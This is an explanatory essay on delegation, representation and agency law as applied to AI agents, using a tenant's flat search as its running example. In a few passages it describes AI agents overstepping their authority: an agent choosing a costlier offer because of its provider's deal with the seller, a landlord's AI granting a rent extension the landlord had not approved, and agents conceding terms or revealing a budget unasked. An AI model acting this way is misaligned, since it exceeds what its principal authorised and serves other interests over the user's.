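# Delegation and representation in decisions made with AI: keeping a human as the final decision-maker

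## Principals, agents and delegated authority

Delegation is giving someone else a decision right, within stated limits and usually with the option of taking it back. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a question, so that other people treat the result as settled. The person or body who gives the right is the principal, and whoever acts for the principal is the agent. Solicitors, brokers and company managers have long worked as agents. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, now do some of the same work, and they often write and negotiate in their users' names. Acting in another's name is representation, which can come with or without a decision right.

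Suppose Mara asks an AI agent to find and rent her a flat for at most €1,400 a month. The agent can search listings, rank them, write to landlords, bargain and sign a lease. How much of the decision she has delegated depends on which of these steps the agent performs and what she can still do to change or stop them.

### The steps of a decision

Renting a flat takes at least six steps. Mara sets the goal. Then somebody finds the options, ranks them, chooses one, and carries out the choice by bargaining and signing. Afterwards somebody reviews the result against what Mara wanted. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation, which closely match finding, ranking, choosing and carrying out. Their list omits goal-setting and review, which a principal would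 normally expect to keep.

In practice, the agent ends up setting some of the goals. Mara has named a price but has not mentioned noise, the commute, the deposit or the length of the lease, so an agent that accepts a fifty-minute commute is deciding part of her goal for her. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to such systems fails, treats this as the main difference from older automation, arguing that traditional systems worked within fixed sets of actions, whereas AI agents interpret vague instructions and so have more discretion.

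Renters already use AI for the early steps of an apartment search. *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes tools that narrow a search to a renter's preferences, answer questions about a property and schedule tours. *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that renters' agents scan listings in the city while landlords' bots vet applicants. The results have been uneven. *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (SmarterArticles, 2026) retells the case of a 23-year-old renter who had ChatGPT and Claude draw up a shortlist by price and location. Some of the flats were outside his limits, and he eventually found a home by word of mouth.

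Agents also make choices and carry them out, most plainly in shopping. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Reviewing the result is harder to delegate completely, because an agent can check a lease against Mara's €1,400 rent limit, but only she can tell whether this is the flat she wanted.

### What delegation is, and what it is not

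Researchers on AI agents define delegation in several ways, and the differences matter for Mara. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines it as "transfer of task execution authority", which is too weak for her case because it also covers a courier who takes a signed lease to the landlord but decides nothing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, which software cannot take on, for legal reasons explained below. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where delegation means passing one's contractual duties to another party, as a builder does with a subcontractor. But Mara has no duty to rent a flat. She hands over the power to decide which flat to rent and on what terms. If the agent picks a flat and signs the lease, the landlord stops showing it without waiting for Mara to make her own choice.

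A person who uses a tool keeps that power. On an ordinary rental site, Mara sets a maximum price, ticks a box for parking and gets back whatever matches, so the site has no choice to make. The difference between using a tool and delegating is one of degree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* places the boundary at tasks more complex than a software subroutine would handle, but discretion seems the better test, because even a very complex calculation can leave nothing to choose.

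Mara also keeps the power to decide when she asks for advice. An agent may read four hundred listings and recommend one flat, but she can ignore the recommendation, and nothing is decided until she answers.

Granting access is easy to confuse with delegation, because with software the two usually happen together. To let the agent write to landlords, Mara gives it access to her e-mail account. The agent could also use that account to resign from her job, which she has not authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one form of this gap between access and authority as "authority drift", in which the permission in effect at a tool becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the authority the principal granted at the start of the task. *Overlaying Governance* identifies part of the cause: it is easier to limit which resources an agent can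 reach than to limit everything it might do with them. As a result, the agent's authority is often stated only in ordinary language, even when its access is precisely specified in software.

Delegation becomes abdication when the principal keeps no power to revoke it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), the standard summary of American common law on agency, a principal can end an agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. There are exceptions, such as a power that a borrower gives a lender as security for a debt, but the holder uses such a power for their own or a third person's benefit, and the Institute treats it as distinct from an agent's authority. The official commentary, quoted in Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), adds that the principal must remain able to assess the agent's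 performance and give it instructions throughout. If Mara cannot find out what her agent is doing, or cannot reach it, she has come close to abdicating even though she has lost no rights.

### Assent, control and authority

Under the Restatement, agency requires that principal and agent both assent to the relationship, that the agent act on the principal's behalf, and that the agent be subject to the principal's control. Control is often the deciding condition in hard cases, since paying for an activity and hoping to gain from it do not by themselves make someone a principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a woman sued over an e-mail, posted on a website, that accused her of possessing looted paintings. The site's commercial sponsor had paid the operator $8,000, but the judges agreed that this did not make the sponsor a principal, because the sponsorship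 agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published.

Agency is also a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. Riedl and Desai give the example of a buyer who wants an item for under $500. The buyer's AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but chooses the $450 offer, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Mara faces the same risk if her agent's provider also earns fees from landlords, and since she sees only the flat it chose, she may never find out.

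An agent's authority determines what the agent may do for the principal, and the Restatement distinguishes two kinds. An agent has *actual authority* when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act, based on what the principal has said or done. Instructions always leave gaps, so some actual authority is implied. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose employer says at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although others would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because the delivery was urgent and the employer had said nothing about cost.

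Suppose Mara had hired a human flat-finder. He could reasonably believe that she wanted him to write to landlords and arrange viewings. It is much more doubtful that he could reasonably believe she wanted him to agree to a five-year lease at €1,390 with no way to end it early. The lease is within the only numerical limit she gave, but a reasonable person would ask her first.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances do not count. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, another of DeMott's cases, a man bought railcars as scrap while using an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued the company and lost. The address showed some connection with the company,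 but the court reasoned that if access to an address alone conferred authority, the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president.

The doctrine can also bind a principal who has limited the agent's authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, decided in 1917, the company had told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the revenue from each recital. The agent hired them on ordinary unconditional terms. The singers knew nothing of the restriction and had no reason to suspect it, so the company had to honour the deal. On that reasoning, if Mara introduced her human flat-finder to a landlord as the person who would settle the lease, her private ceiling of €1,400 might not save her from a lease at €1,450. She could seek to recover the loss from the flat-finder. His apparent authority would continue even after she dismissed him, for as long as the landlord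 could reasonably believe that he still acted for her.

### Software that is not an agent, and contracts that nobody read

Mara's AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. DeMott explains that only a person can be one, whether a human being or a body such as a company, because an agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations. A computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The user therefore bears the consequences when the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw. The user cannot argue that the program acted outside the scope of its work, as an employer sometimes can about an employee.

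Desai and Riedl add two reasons: software cannot assent to a relationship, and the threat of liability does not deter it. A human agent who oversteps may have to pay the difference, go without reimbursement or lose wages, but a program has no money or wages to lose. They still find agency law useful as a list of harms for engineers to design against. They also think software compares well with human agents on the duty to report what they know, because a developer can require a program to report and leave it little room to disobey, while a human agent has plenty.

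Even if a program is only an instrument, American law lets it form a contract that no person has reviewed, under a rule that predates the current technology. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for the states to adopt, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's enacted version of the central rule. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. Contracts rest on agreement, and the uniform act's drafters explained in their commentary that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They had simple cases in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer when figures fall within preset bounds.

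The rule carries over to Mara's agent without much strain. If it and a landlord's leasing system agree on a flat at three in the morning, there can be a contract before anybody wakes up. (Her own lease would normally fall under the law of the place where the flat is; the American rules serve here because they spell the matter out.)

Section 14 has a limited effect, because ordinary contract law still determines the terms and the Act covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act also treats human and machine errors differently. It lets a person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's machine get out of the contract, if the machine offered no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. The drafters did not extend this to errors by the machine itself, for which the user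 must rely on any agreed security procedure or on the general law of mistake. So Mara might escape a lease after mistyping a figure into a landlord's system, but have a harder time if her own agent misread the figure.

The drafters also assumed software that kept within its preset programming. They foresaw programs with "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. The idea that using a machine implies intending what it does is easiest to accept when the user could have roughly predicted its actions. When an agent accepts a clause that Mara never thought about, her only intention is her general decision to put the agent to work.

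Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, reports that a North Carolina apartment complex's AI agent, Olivia, gave a tenant named Laura Mack until 30 November to pay $4,000 in overdue rent. The landlord evicted her anyway, on the ground that Olivia had acted without its knowledge, and Mack has gone to court. On DeMott's account, the landlord's ignorance is a weak defence because the message came from its own instrument. The reasoning behind apparent authority also weakens the defence, since the complex had told residents in December 2025 that the AI could handle their questions about rent, and the e-mails bore the complex's name. Whether a promise of extra time binds a landlord at all is a separate question of contract law. Desai and Riedl recount a similar case in which Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could get a discount.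 A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" said.

### Two scales of automation

The law treats Mara's agent as the same instrument whether it asks her about everything or nothing. Engineers have found these differences in autonomy more useful. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The table applies its ten levels, in their usual condensed form, to Mara's flat.

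| Level | What the computer does | Mara's agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | Mara reads the listings herself |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | Lists every flat under €1,400 |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Sends her five flats |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends one flat |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Signs once Mara says yes |
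| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Signs at six o'clock unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Signs and sends her the lease |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Signs, and tells her when she enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Signs, and judges whether she needs to know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Signs, and takes no notice of her |

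At levels 2 to 4 the agent advises Mara. At level 5 it carries out a choice she has approved, and from level 7 upward it makes the choice itself. Level 6 falls in between, because the lease goes through unless she objects. Level 10, taken literally, means she has given up all authority over the decision.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that Sheridan and Verplank drew up the original table for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. Mara's agent, for example, may discard listings at level 10, without ever mentioning them, and sign at level 5, so no single level describes it. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run in order of power. Even at a low level, it is unclear who is in charge if the machine filters the options and the human has no other way to learn what they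 were.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base a newer scale on the user's role over a whole task. As an *operator*, Mara runs the search and calls on the agent to summarise a listing or draft a message. As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. As a *consultant*, she leaves the agent to run the search for weeks while it asks her questions, such as whether she would give up a balcony for a shorter commute. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over directly. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs her consent, such as signing. As an *observer*, she can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. An observer therefore has less control than a principal is expected to have under the Restatement, because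 a principal can also give instructions along the way.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale's five roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate it by describing one agent, with the same model and tools, under each of the five roles. An agent able to sign leases can still be designed to ask before signing. This fits the current market, where most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

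The two scales do not match exactly. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 has no clear counterpart among the five roles, because at level 6 the agent proceeds unless the human vetoes the action in time, whereas an agent with an approver waits until the human approves. Neither scale measures how much authority the agent has. An agent that books viewings without consulting Mara ranks higher on both scales than one that waits for her approval before signing a lease, even though the viewings commit her to very little and the lease commits her to a year's rent.

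## Representation and how it differs from delegation

When Mara's agent books a viewing for Thursday at six, the landlord expects Mara to come. The agent has represented her by speaking in her name, whether or not she also delegated to it any of the decision about which flat to rent. Representation and delegation can each occur without the other. A principal who confuses them may take the wrong precaution, such as forbidding her agent to sign anything while letting it write anything to landlords.

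### Pitkin's analysis

Most modern discussion of representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. She examined how people ordinarily use the word, starting from the idea that to represent someone is to make an absent person present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four views of representation she found in that usage.

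The *formalistic* view concerns how a representative gains the position (authorisation) and how the represented can punish the representative afterwards or demand a response (accountability). Neither includes a standard for good conduct. A member of parliament who won a fair election and faces another in four years counts as a representative on this view, however badly he does the job. Similarly, Mara authorised her agent and can cancel her subscription, but neither fact shows that it bargained well for her.

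*Descriptive* representation means resembling the people represented, and its standard is how accurate the likeness is. A parliament, for example, represents a country descriptively if its members are like the population in characteristics such as sex, occupation or experience. AI models of a person's preferences are meant to be a likeness of this kind. *Symbolic* representation means standing for something, as a monarch stands for a nation, and it succeeds to the extent that the people represented accept the symbol. *Substantive* representation means acting for others, and its standard is whether the results serve their interests. Theorists disagree about whether people's expressed preferences or some objective standard defines those interests.

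Pitkin denied that acting for others means imitating them. In her example, a man attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. If the man did what Jones would do, he would panic at the numbers and probably choose badly, which is not his job. He has to ask either what Jones would want or what would be good for Jones, and these can differ.

The book is best known for the puzzle that, in Pitkin's words, "the represented must be both present and not present". A representative who only relays messages is not really acting, but if he ignores what the represented want, they are not present in what he does. Pitkin kept both requirements by holding that the representative must pursue the interests of the represented while treating them as people capable of judging for themselves. He can act without being asked, but their wishes must always be able to affect what he does.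 Conflict between him and the represented should then be rare. When it occurs, he owes them a good reason in terms of their own interests, and if he is persistently at odds with them without such a reason, he no longer represents them.

Suppose Mara's agent turns down a flat she would have liked, because the basement has flooded twice. It still represents her, as long as it tells her why and she can overrule it next time. An agent that turned down every flat she liked would not represent her, even if it judged flats better than she did.

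Later writers have questioned how much of this depends on rewards and punishments. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through explaining what one did and why. She argues that punishment often works poorly, and that it can be more efficient to choose an agent who already has their own reasons to do what the principal wants, and then ask for explanations. Threats do not work on software, so Mara has to rely on something like Mansbridge's method. The method is harder to apply to a program because she cannot interview it about its motives, and her best evidence may be who pays its provider.

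### Bound delegates and trustees

An older, practical form of Pitkin's puzzle is whether a representative must follow instructions. On 3 November 1774, Edmund Burke had just won a seat in Parliament for Bristol, and his fellow member had told the voters that their instructions should be binding. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that he owed the voters hard work and would put their interests before his own, but that he also owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion.

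Burke argued that voters' instructions should not bind their representative, because lawmaking depends on reasoning. He saw no sense in a system where "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", with the deciders perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a meeting of ambassadors from rival places, so he thought Bristol's member should not help the city get something plainly harmful to the rest of the country.

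Only the argument about information carries over to Mara. Her agent is in the exchange with the landlord and learns things that she did not know when she wrote her instructions, such as that he would drop the rent for a tenant who moves in early. But her agent has no assembly to belong to and no general good to deliberate about. It is exactly the ambassador that Burke refused to be, so it lacks the strongest ground he had for overriding the people who sent him. (The voters of Bristol kept a remedy of their own. In 1780, facing defeat there, Burke withdrew from the contest.)

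Political theorists call a representative who follows instructions a *delegate* and one who follows his own judgement a *trustee*. This use of "delegate" can be confusing, because such a representative has little discretion, whereas delegating a decision to someone gives them discretion. Here, "bound delegate" means a representative who must follow instructions. Even specialists confuse the two senses. The encyclopedia links James Madison to the delegate position by quoting his description of representative government as "the delegation of the government" to a few elected citizens, but that phrase describes handing over power and does not mention instructions.

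Few people hold either position in its pure form, and Pitkin listed several between them. A representative might use some discretion but consult the voters before doing anything new or controversial. He might act on his best guess about their wishes until they instruct him, and then obey. Or he might do as he thinks best except where he made a campaign promise. Mara could give her agent any of these rules. Under the consultation rule, it would haggle over the rent by itself but stop to consult her when a landlord raised something she had never mentioned, such as a ban on pets.

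### Deciding for people who cannot decide

In medicine, a representative must sometimes decide for a principal who can give no instructions. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is about surrogates, the relatives or others who decide for patients unable to do so. If the patient left no valid advance instructions, a surrogate can follow one of two standards. *Substituted judgement* requires the choice the patient would have made if able to choose, while *best interests* requires the choice that would be best for the patient.

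The standards conflict when a patient's values are unusual. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion to live, but she refused transfusions on religious grounds all her adult life. Substituted judgement requires her surrogate to refuse. On a narrow view of best interests, which counts survival and health, the surrogate should consent. Buchanan and Brock give priority to substituted judgement where there is good evidence of what the patient would have wanted, because it respects her as someone who ran her own life. Substituted judgement can't be applied to a newborn, who has never had values, so the surrogate has to use best interests.

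Unlike a bound delegate, a surrogate applying substituted judgement receives no instructions. The surrogate has to work out what the person would choose and has full power to settle the matter, and the standard governs how to use that power. It applies only when the person cannot be asked, and Mara can be reached by telephone. If her agent guesses what she would say about a ground-floor flat instead of asking her, it needs some further justification, such as a landlord who wants an answer within the hour.

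### Four combinations

Delegation and representation vary independently, which gives four cases.

| Combination | Human example | Mara's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | An analyst who writes a report for a client | Ranks the listings for Mara and contacts nobody |
| Representation without a decision right | A messenger, or a lawyer who must bring every offer back to the client | Writes to landlords in Mara's name, passes on her offers and brings back the replies |
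| A decision right without representation | An arbitrator, or a contractor who chooses how to do the work | Chooses between two flats for Mara and a friend, who have promised each other to accept its choice and will sign for themselves |
| Both | An attorney with power to sign | Chooses a flat, agrees the terms and signs the lease in Mara's name |

An arbitrator decides a dispute for parties who have agreed in advance to accept the ruling as final, but she represents neither of them. Similarly, a contractor renovating a bathroom may choose the pipes and buy them in his own name, so an unpaid supplier pursues him rather than the householder. A lawyer, by contrast, represents the client but may lack the power to decide. In the United States, the client decides whether to settle a lawsuit, so a lawyer who has argued for months in the client's name must still bring the final offer back unless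 the client gave permission to settle in advance.

Elected politicians mostly belong in the last row, because they vote in their constituents' name and their votes determine the law. A strictly bound delegate is closer to the messenger, because the voters have already decided and he reports their decision.

The combinations also call for different safeguards. If Mara takes away her agent's power to sign, she takes back the decision about the lease, but landlords will still treat its messages as coming from her. If she instead requires it to tell landlords that it is an AI system acting for her, they will know better whom they are dealing with, but the agent can still make the same decisions as before.

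### Messengers and representatives in German law

German civil law draws a closely related distinction between a representative (*Stellvertreter*), who makes his own declaration in the principal's name, and a messenger (*Bote*), who carries a declaration the principal has already made. The Universität des Saarlandes law course text *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug* describes the messenger as a "letter on legs". Legal consequences depend on this distinction.

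Suppose Mara sends her friend Jonas to offer a landlord €1,300 a month for a flat in Leipzig. He misremembers and says €1,330, and the landlord agrees. Because Jonas was a messenger, the offer was Mara's, although he conveyed it incorrectly. Under section 120 of the German Civil Code, she can avoid the contract on the same terms as if she had made a mistake herself. She would have to act without undue delay once she found out. She would also owe the landlord any loss he suffered by relying on the contract, up to what it was worth to him, unless he knew or should have known of the error.

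Now suppose that she had told Jonas to get the best rent he could below €1,400, and he settled on €1,330. He was her representative, the declaration was his own, and under section 164 it takes effect directly for and against her. She is bound even if she would have held out for a lower rent. His state of mind also counts instead of hers. If he noticed damp in the bedroom and forgot to mention it, she is treated as having known about it wherever the tenant's knowledge matters legally. But if he acts on her specific instructions, she cannot rely on his not knowing something she knew herself.

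A representative needs some legal capacity because he makes his own declaration. In Germany, limited legal capacity begins at seven, so a six-year-old can carry a message but cannot act as a representative.

The landlord cannot see what Mara told Jonas in private, so German law classifies Jonas by how he appeared. According to course notes from Universität Trier, the test is how much room for decision he seemed to have from the viewpoint of a reasonable recipient. The Saarland text adds that such room is evidence of a representative but is not essential. It mentions the representative "mit gebundener Marschroute" (on a fixed marching route), whose authority allows him only one course. If Mara authorises Jonas to sign at exactly €1,300 and on no other terms, he can bind her but has nothing to choose. German law counts him as a representative, but in the four-case table he belongs beside the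 messenger because Mara has settled the question. The power to bind someone is therefore separate from the freedom to choose for them, although a representative usually has both.

Software does not fit neatly into either category. A program has no legal capacity, which seems to rule it out as a representative on a direct reading of the Civil Code. It can serve as a messenger, and section 120 covers "facilities" as well as people, so if Mara's agent misstated her €1,300, she would have the same remedy as with Jonas. But if she let it bargain and it arrived at €1,330 by itself, there would be no original message for it to have misstated. In *Entscheidung und Bindung im Stellvertretungsrecht*, Samari (2022) examines whether the rules on representatives could apply to computer systems directly or by analogy, and considers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's account of automation as part of that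 question. The answer would have practical effects. When a human representative exceeds his authority and the principal refuses the deal, section 179 generally lets the other side demand performance or damages from him personally, but a landlord who dealt with a program would have no comparable person to sue.

### Cases that strain the distinction

The Trier notes allow a messenger no influence over the content of the declaration, but an AI agent composes nearly every sentence it sends. By choosing the words, it may end up choosing the terms. Much of this wording is harmless; for example, calling a flat "lovely" rather than "very nice" changes nobody's obligations. Samari discusses such "stylistic freedom" as a question about discretion over content.

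Small changes in wording can still have large effects. Mara asks her agent to find out whether €1,300 might be acceptable, and it writes that she will take the flat for €1,300. Under section 145 of the code, an offer binds the person who makes it unless they have ruled this out, so if the landlord accepts in time, she may have a lease. In another case, the landlord offers the flat at €1,380, Mara tells the agent to accept, and it adds that she assumes the parking space is included. Section 150 treats an acceptance with alterations as a rejection combined with a new offer, so the landlord is free to rent to somebody else. The sensible test of whether the agent was deciding something is whether different wording would have left different terms on offer. Mara could reduce the risk by fixing the rent, starting date and length of the lease herself and letting the agent write only the rest of the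 message.

An advocate's concessions raise a harder problem. Suppose the agent has no power to sign, and the landlord knows this. While bargaining, it tells him Mara would accept a two-year minimum stay in return for a lower rent. This probably doesn't bind her legally. Under Section 154, in case of doubt, there is no contract until the parties have agreed on every point either wanted settled, and agreement on single points is not binding even if written down. But the landlord has planned around two years, and ten other people want the flat. If Mara withdraws the concession, he will probably choose one of them.

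Under the definitions used here, she still holds the decision right, because the landlord knows that nothing is final until she signs. But it is hard to believe that she decided on the two years. Much depends on what happens if she refuses. If she only has to send an awkward e-mail, the choice is still hers in substance, but if she would lose the flat, the agent has settled the length of her stay without permission.

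The agent might also reveal the most she would pay. If the landlord asks about her budget, it might truthfully answer that she can pay up to €1,400 a month. This is not an offer, so it doesn't commit her to anything, but it can still weaken her position. If the landlord would have accepted €1,250, two equally patient bargainers might have settled halfway, at €1,325. Now that he knows her limit, he has every reason to hold out for €1,400, which would cost her an extra €75 a month, or €900 over a year. Unlike a concession, which can at least be formally withdrawn, the disclosure cannot be undone.

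The landlord believes the figure because he assumes the agent knows what Mara thinks. Wendy Salkin, whose work the encyclopedia also discusses, describes something similar in politics, where audiences can make a person the informal representative of a group, even one nobody authorised, by treating that person as a credible source on what the group's members want. The leak is therefore a failure of representation that involves no decision right. It also shows a limit of the four-case table, which sorts agents by their powers and not by the harm they can do. Even the analyst in the top row could ruin Mara's position by talking to the wrong person. She needs a rule about what her agent may disclose as well as any rule about what it may sign.

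### The argument from the user's entitlement

If an AI agent only does what its user was already entitled to do, it may seem that nobody has transferred anything important. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue along these lines against websites that block AI agents. They hold that a user who is entitled to use a service should be able to do so through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. On their account, an authorised delegate claims no entitlement of its own, because the principal is exercising hers through it. They compare the agent to a browser, which a website should not choose for its users, and to a medical surrogate, since blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient's own authority.

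They also argue that a site's power to forbid a subscriber to share an account with a friend should not extend to sharing it with an AI agent, because the friend gets a benefit he might otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent has no private use for the content and was never a potential customer. The argument covers only an agent that stays within the scope and purposes its user set, and within the limits that apply to the user. It would not cover an agent that also collected training data for its developer.

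This is a fairly strong argument about access. A rental site that lets Mara read its listings needs some reason to stop her agent from reading them for her, and Pattison and colleagues accept several, including fraud, the cost of heavy traffic and other people's privacy. The reply about private benefit is weaker than it looks, because the agent's provider may profit even if the agent does not. Mara also has limits that no rule states. She can write to perhaps five landlords in an evening, and the sites may depend on that limit.

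Some entitlements cannot be exercised through someone else. The Saarland text gives the examples of marrying and making a will, which German law requires people to do themselves. Being entitled to do something does not by itself entitle a person to have someone else do it, and that further entitlement has to be defended separately in each area. Pattison and colleagues claim only a presumption, which leaves room for such exceptions.

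The argument does not show that Mara still decides. Her entitlement to rent a flat determines whether a landlord or a website may object to her using an agent, not whether she or the agent chose the flat. The agent is comparable to a browser when it fetches pages or sends an acceptance she has approved, but not when it picks a flat, which no browser does. Earlier in the same paper, Pattison and colleagues themselves distinguish AI agents from older bots by the agents' ability to exercise judgement, choose among options and weigh trade-offs. They could answer that Mara is also entitled to let someone else choose for her. This seems right, but in that case she has used her entitlement to give the decision to someone else.

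The medical comparison also supports this view. A surrogate carries the patient's authority, but the surrogate's choice is not automatically the patient's, so medicine assesses it by the standards of substituted judgement and best interests. A patient who cannot speak can exercise her authority only through a surrogate, but Mara can still read the listings herself and write to the landlord if a site blocks her agent.

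## AI systems that stand in for a person's preferences

A stand-in is an AI system that predicts a particular person's preferences and expresses them on that person's behalf. For example, Mara's agent would act as a stand-in if it could not reach her before a landlord's deadline and had to guess her answer. Researchers have proposed stand-ins for public consultations, votes and the treatment of unconscious patients, under names such as "digital twin" and "digital representative". The main dispute is whether a stand-in that predicts well enough should also have the power to decide.

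### Building and scoring a stand-in

An AI system that stands in for a person needs a record of that person. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) lists possible sources for a medical stand-in, including e-mails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, and choice games in which the person trades one good against another. A stand-in that hunts for flats for Mara might use her old leases, the listings she saved and her complaints about past neighbours.

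The developer can put this record into a language model's prompt along with the question, which leaves the model unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the record, which adjusts its parameters towards this person's answers. Fine-tuning also lets the developer give some material more weight, for example by training on health questionnaires more often than on a shopping history.

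A few examples in a prompt may not be enough for a language model to predict a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this with moral decisions, giving models 20 of a person's earlier choices, and found little or no systematic improvement from the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same examples got 82% right when people had to choose, so the examples contained the necessary information. Prompting worked better for medical treatments. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70% of choices correctly. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

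Researchers usually test a stand-in by having it predict answers they withheld from its data. Since people do not always give the same answer twice, a common benchmark is how consistently they answer when asked again later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that stand-ins built from more than 500 answers per person reached 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of that benchmark. This implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. The same stand-ins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested, so a good score on single answers does not guarantee realistic behaviour.

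### Equivalent outcomes

Predicting a person's answers is different from taking part in a decision, where their words matter partly because of how the decision procedure uses them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of a good representative on this distinction.

Jarrett and colleagues describe a person's behaviour as π(u | x), the probability that she says u in situation x. A decision procedure, τ, turns what everyone says into the next situation and eventually into an outcome, ω. A stand-in whose π equals the person's for every u and x would be a clone. Jarrett and colleagues consider this requirement too strong, because a stand-in need not copy features of speech that don't affect the outcome. They also consider it too weak as a practical measure, because small mismatches can grow over several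 rounds.

Jarrett and colleagues' own test compares outcomes. Let Q(ω) be the value of an outcome ω, such as how far each participant agrees with the final decision. The stand-in succeeds if the expected value of Q(ω) is the same with it as with the real person, for every procedure and every Q under consideration. Its score is the largest gap between the two expected values, so zero is perfect. Jarrett and colleagues prove that every clone passes this test but that some systems pass it without being clones. Suppose Mara belongs to a housing cooperative whose procedure counts only whether members support or oppose a proposal, and she would have written three angry paragraphs against one. A stand-in that writes "I oppose this" is not a clone, but it produces the same outcome.

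Under this definition, a stand-in can vote against a person's wishes and still pass, as long as that vote does not change the outcome. If the cooperative votes 180 to 20 by simple majority, Mara's stand-in can vote the opposite way from her and pass the test for that procedure, although it has told her neighbours something false about her in her name. The definition therefore covers a representative's effect on a decision but leaves out part of what it means to speak for someone.

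The experiment used groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom, who discussed political questions such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion without seeing the others'. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each participant critiqued it, and the mediator revised the draft. The stand-ins replaced people only at the critique stage. The data came from 1,662 such discussions with 2,290 participants, and Jarrett and colleagues tested the stand-ins on 462 people whose data had not been used to train the models.

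The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. The prompt contained the participant's opinion on the current question, the draft, and the same person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Stand-ins given only demographic details instead of the writings on other questions did much worse. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model's response included the same warning, while the smaller one's only expressed agreement with the draft. Without fine-tuning, the larger model produced a response that questioned whether there should be a tax at all.

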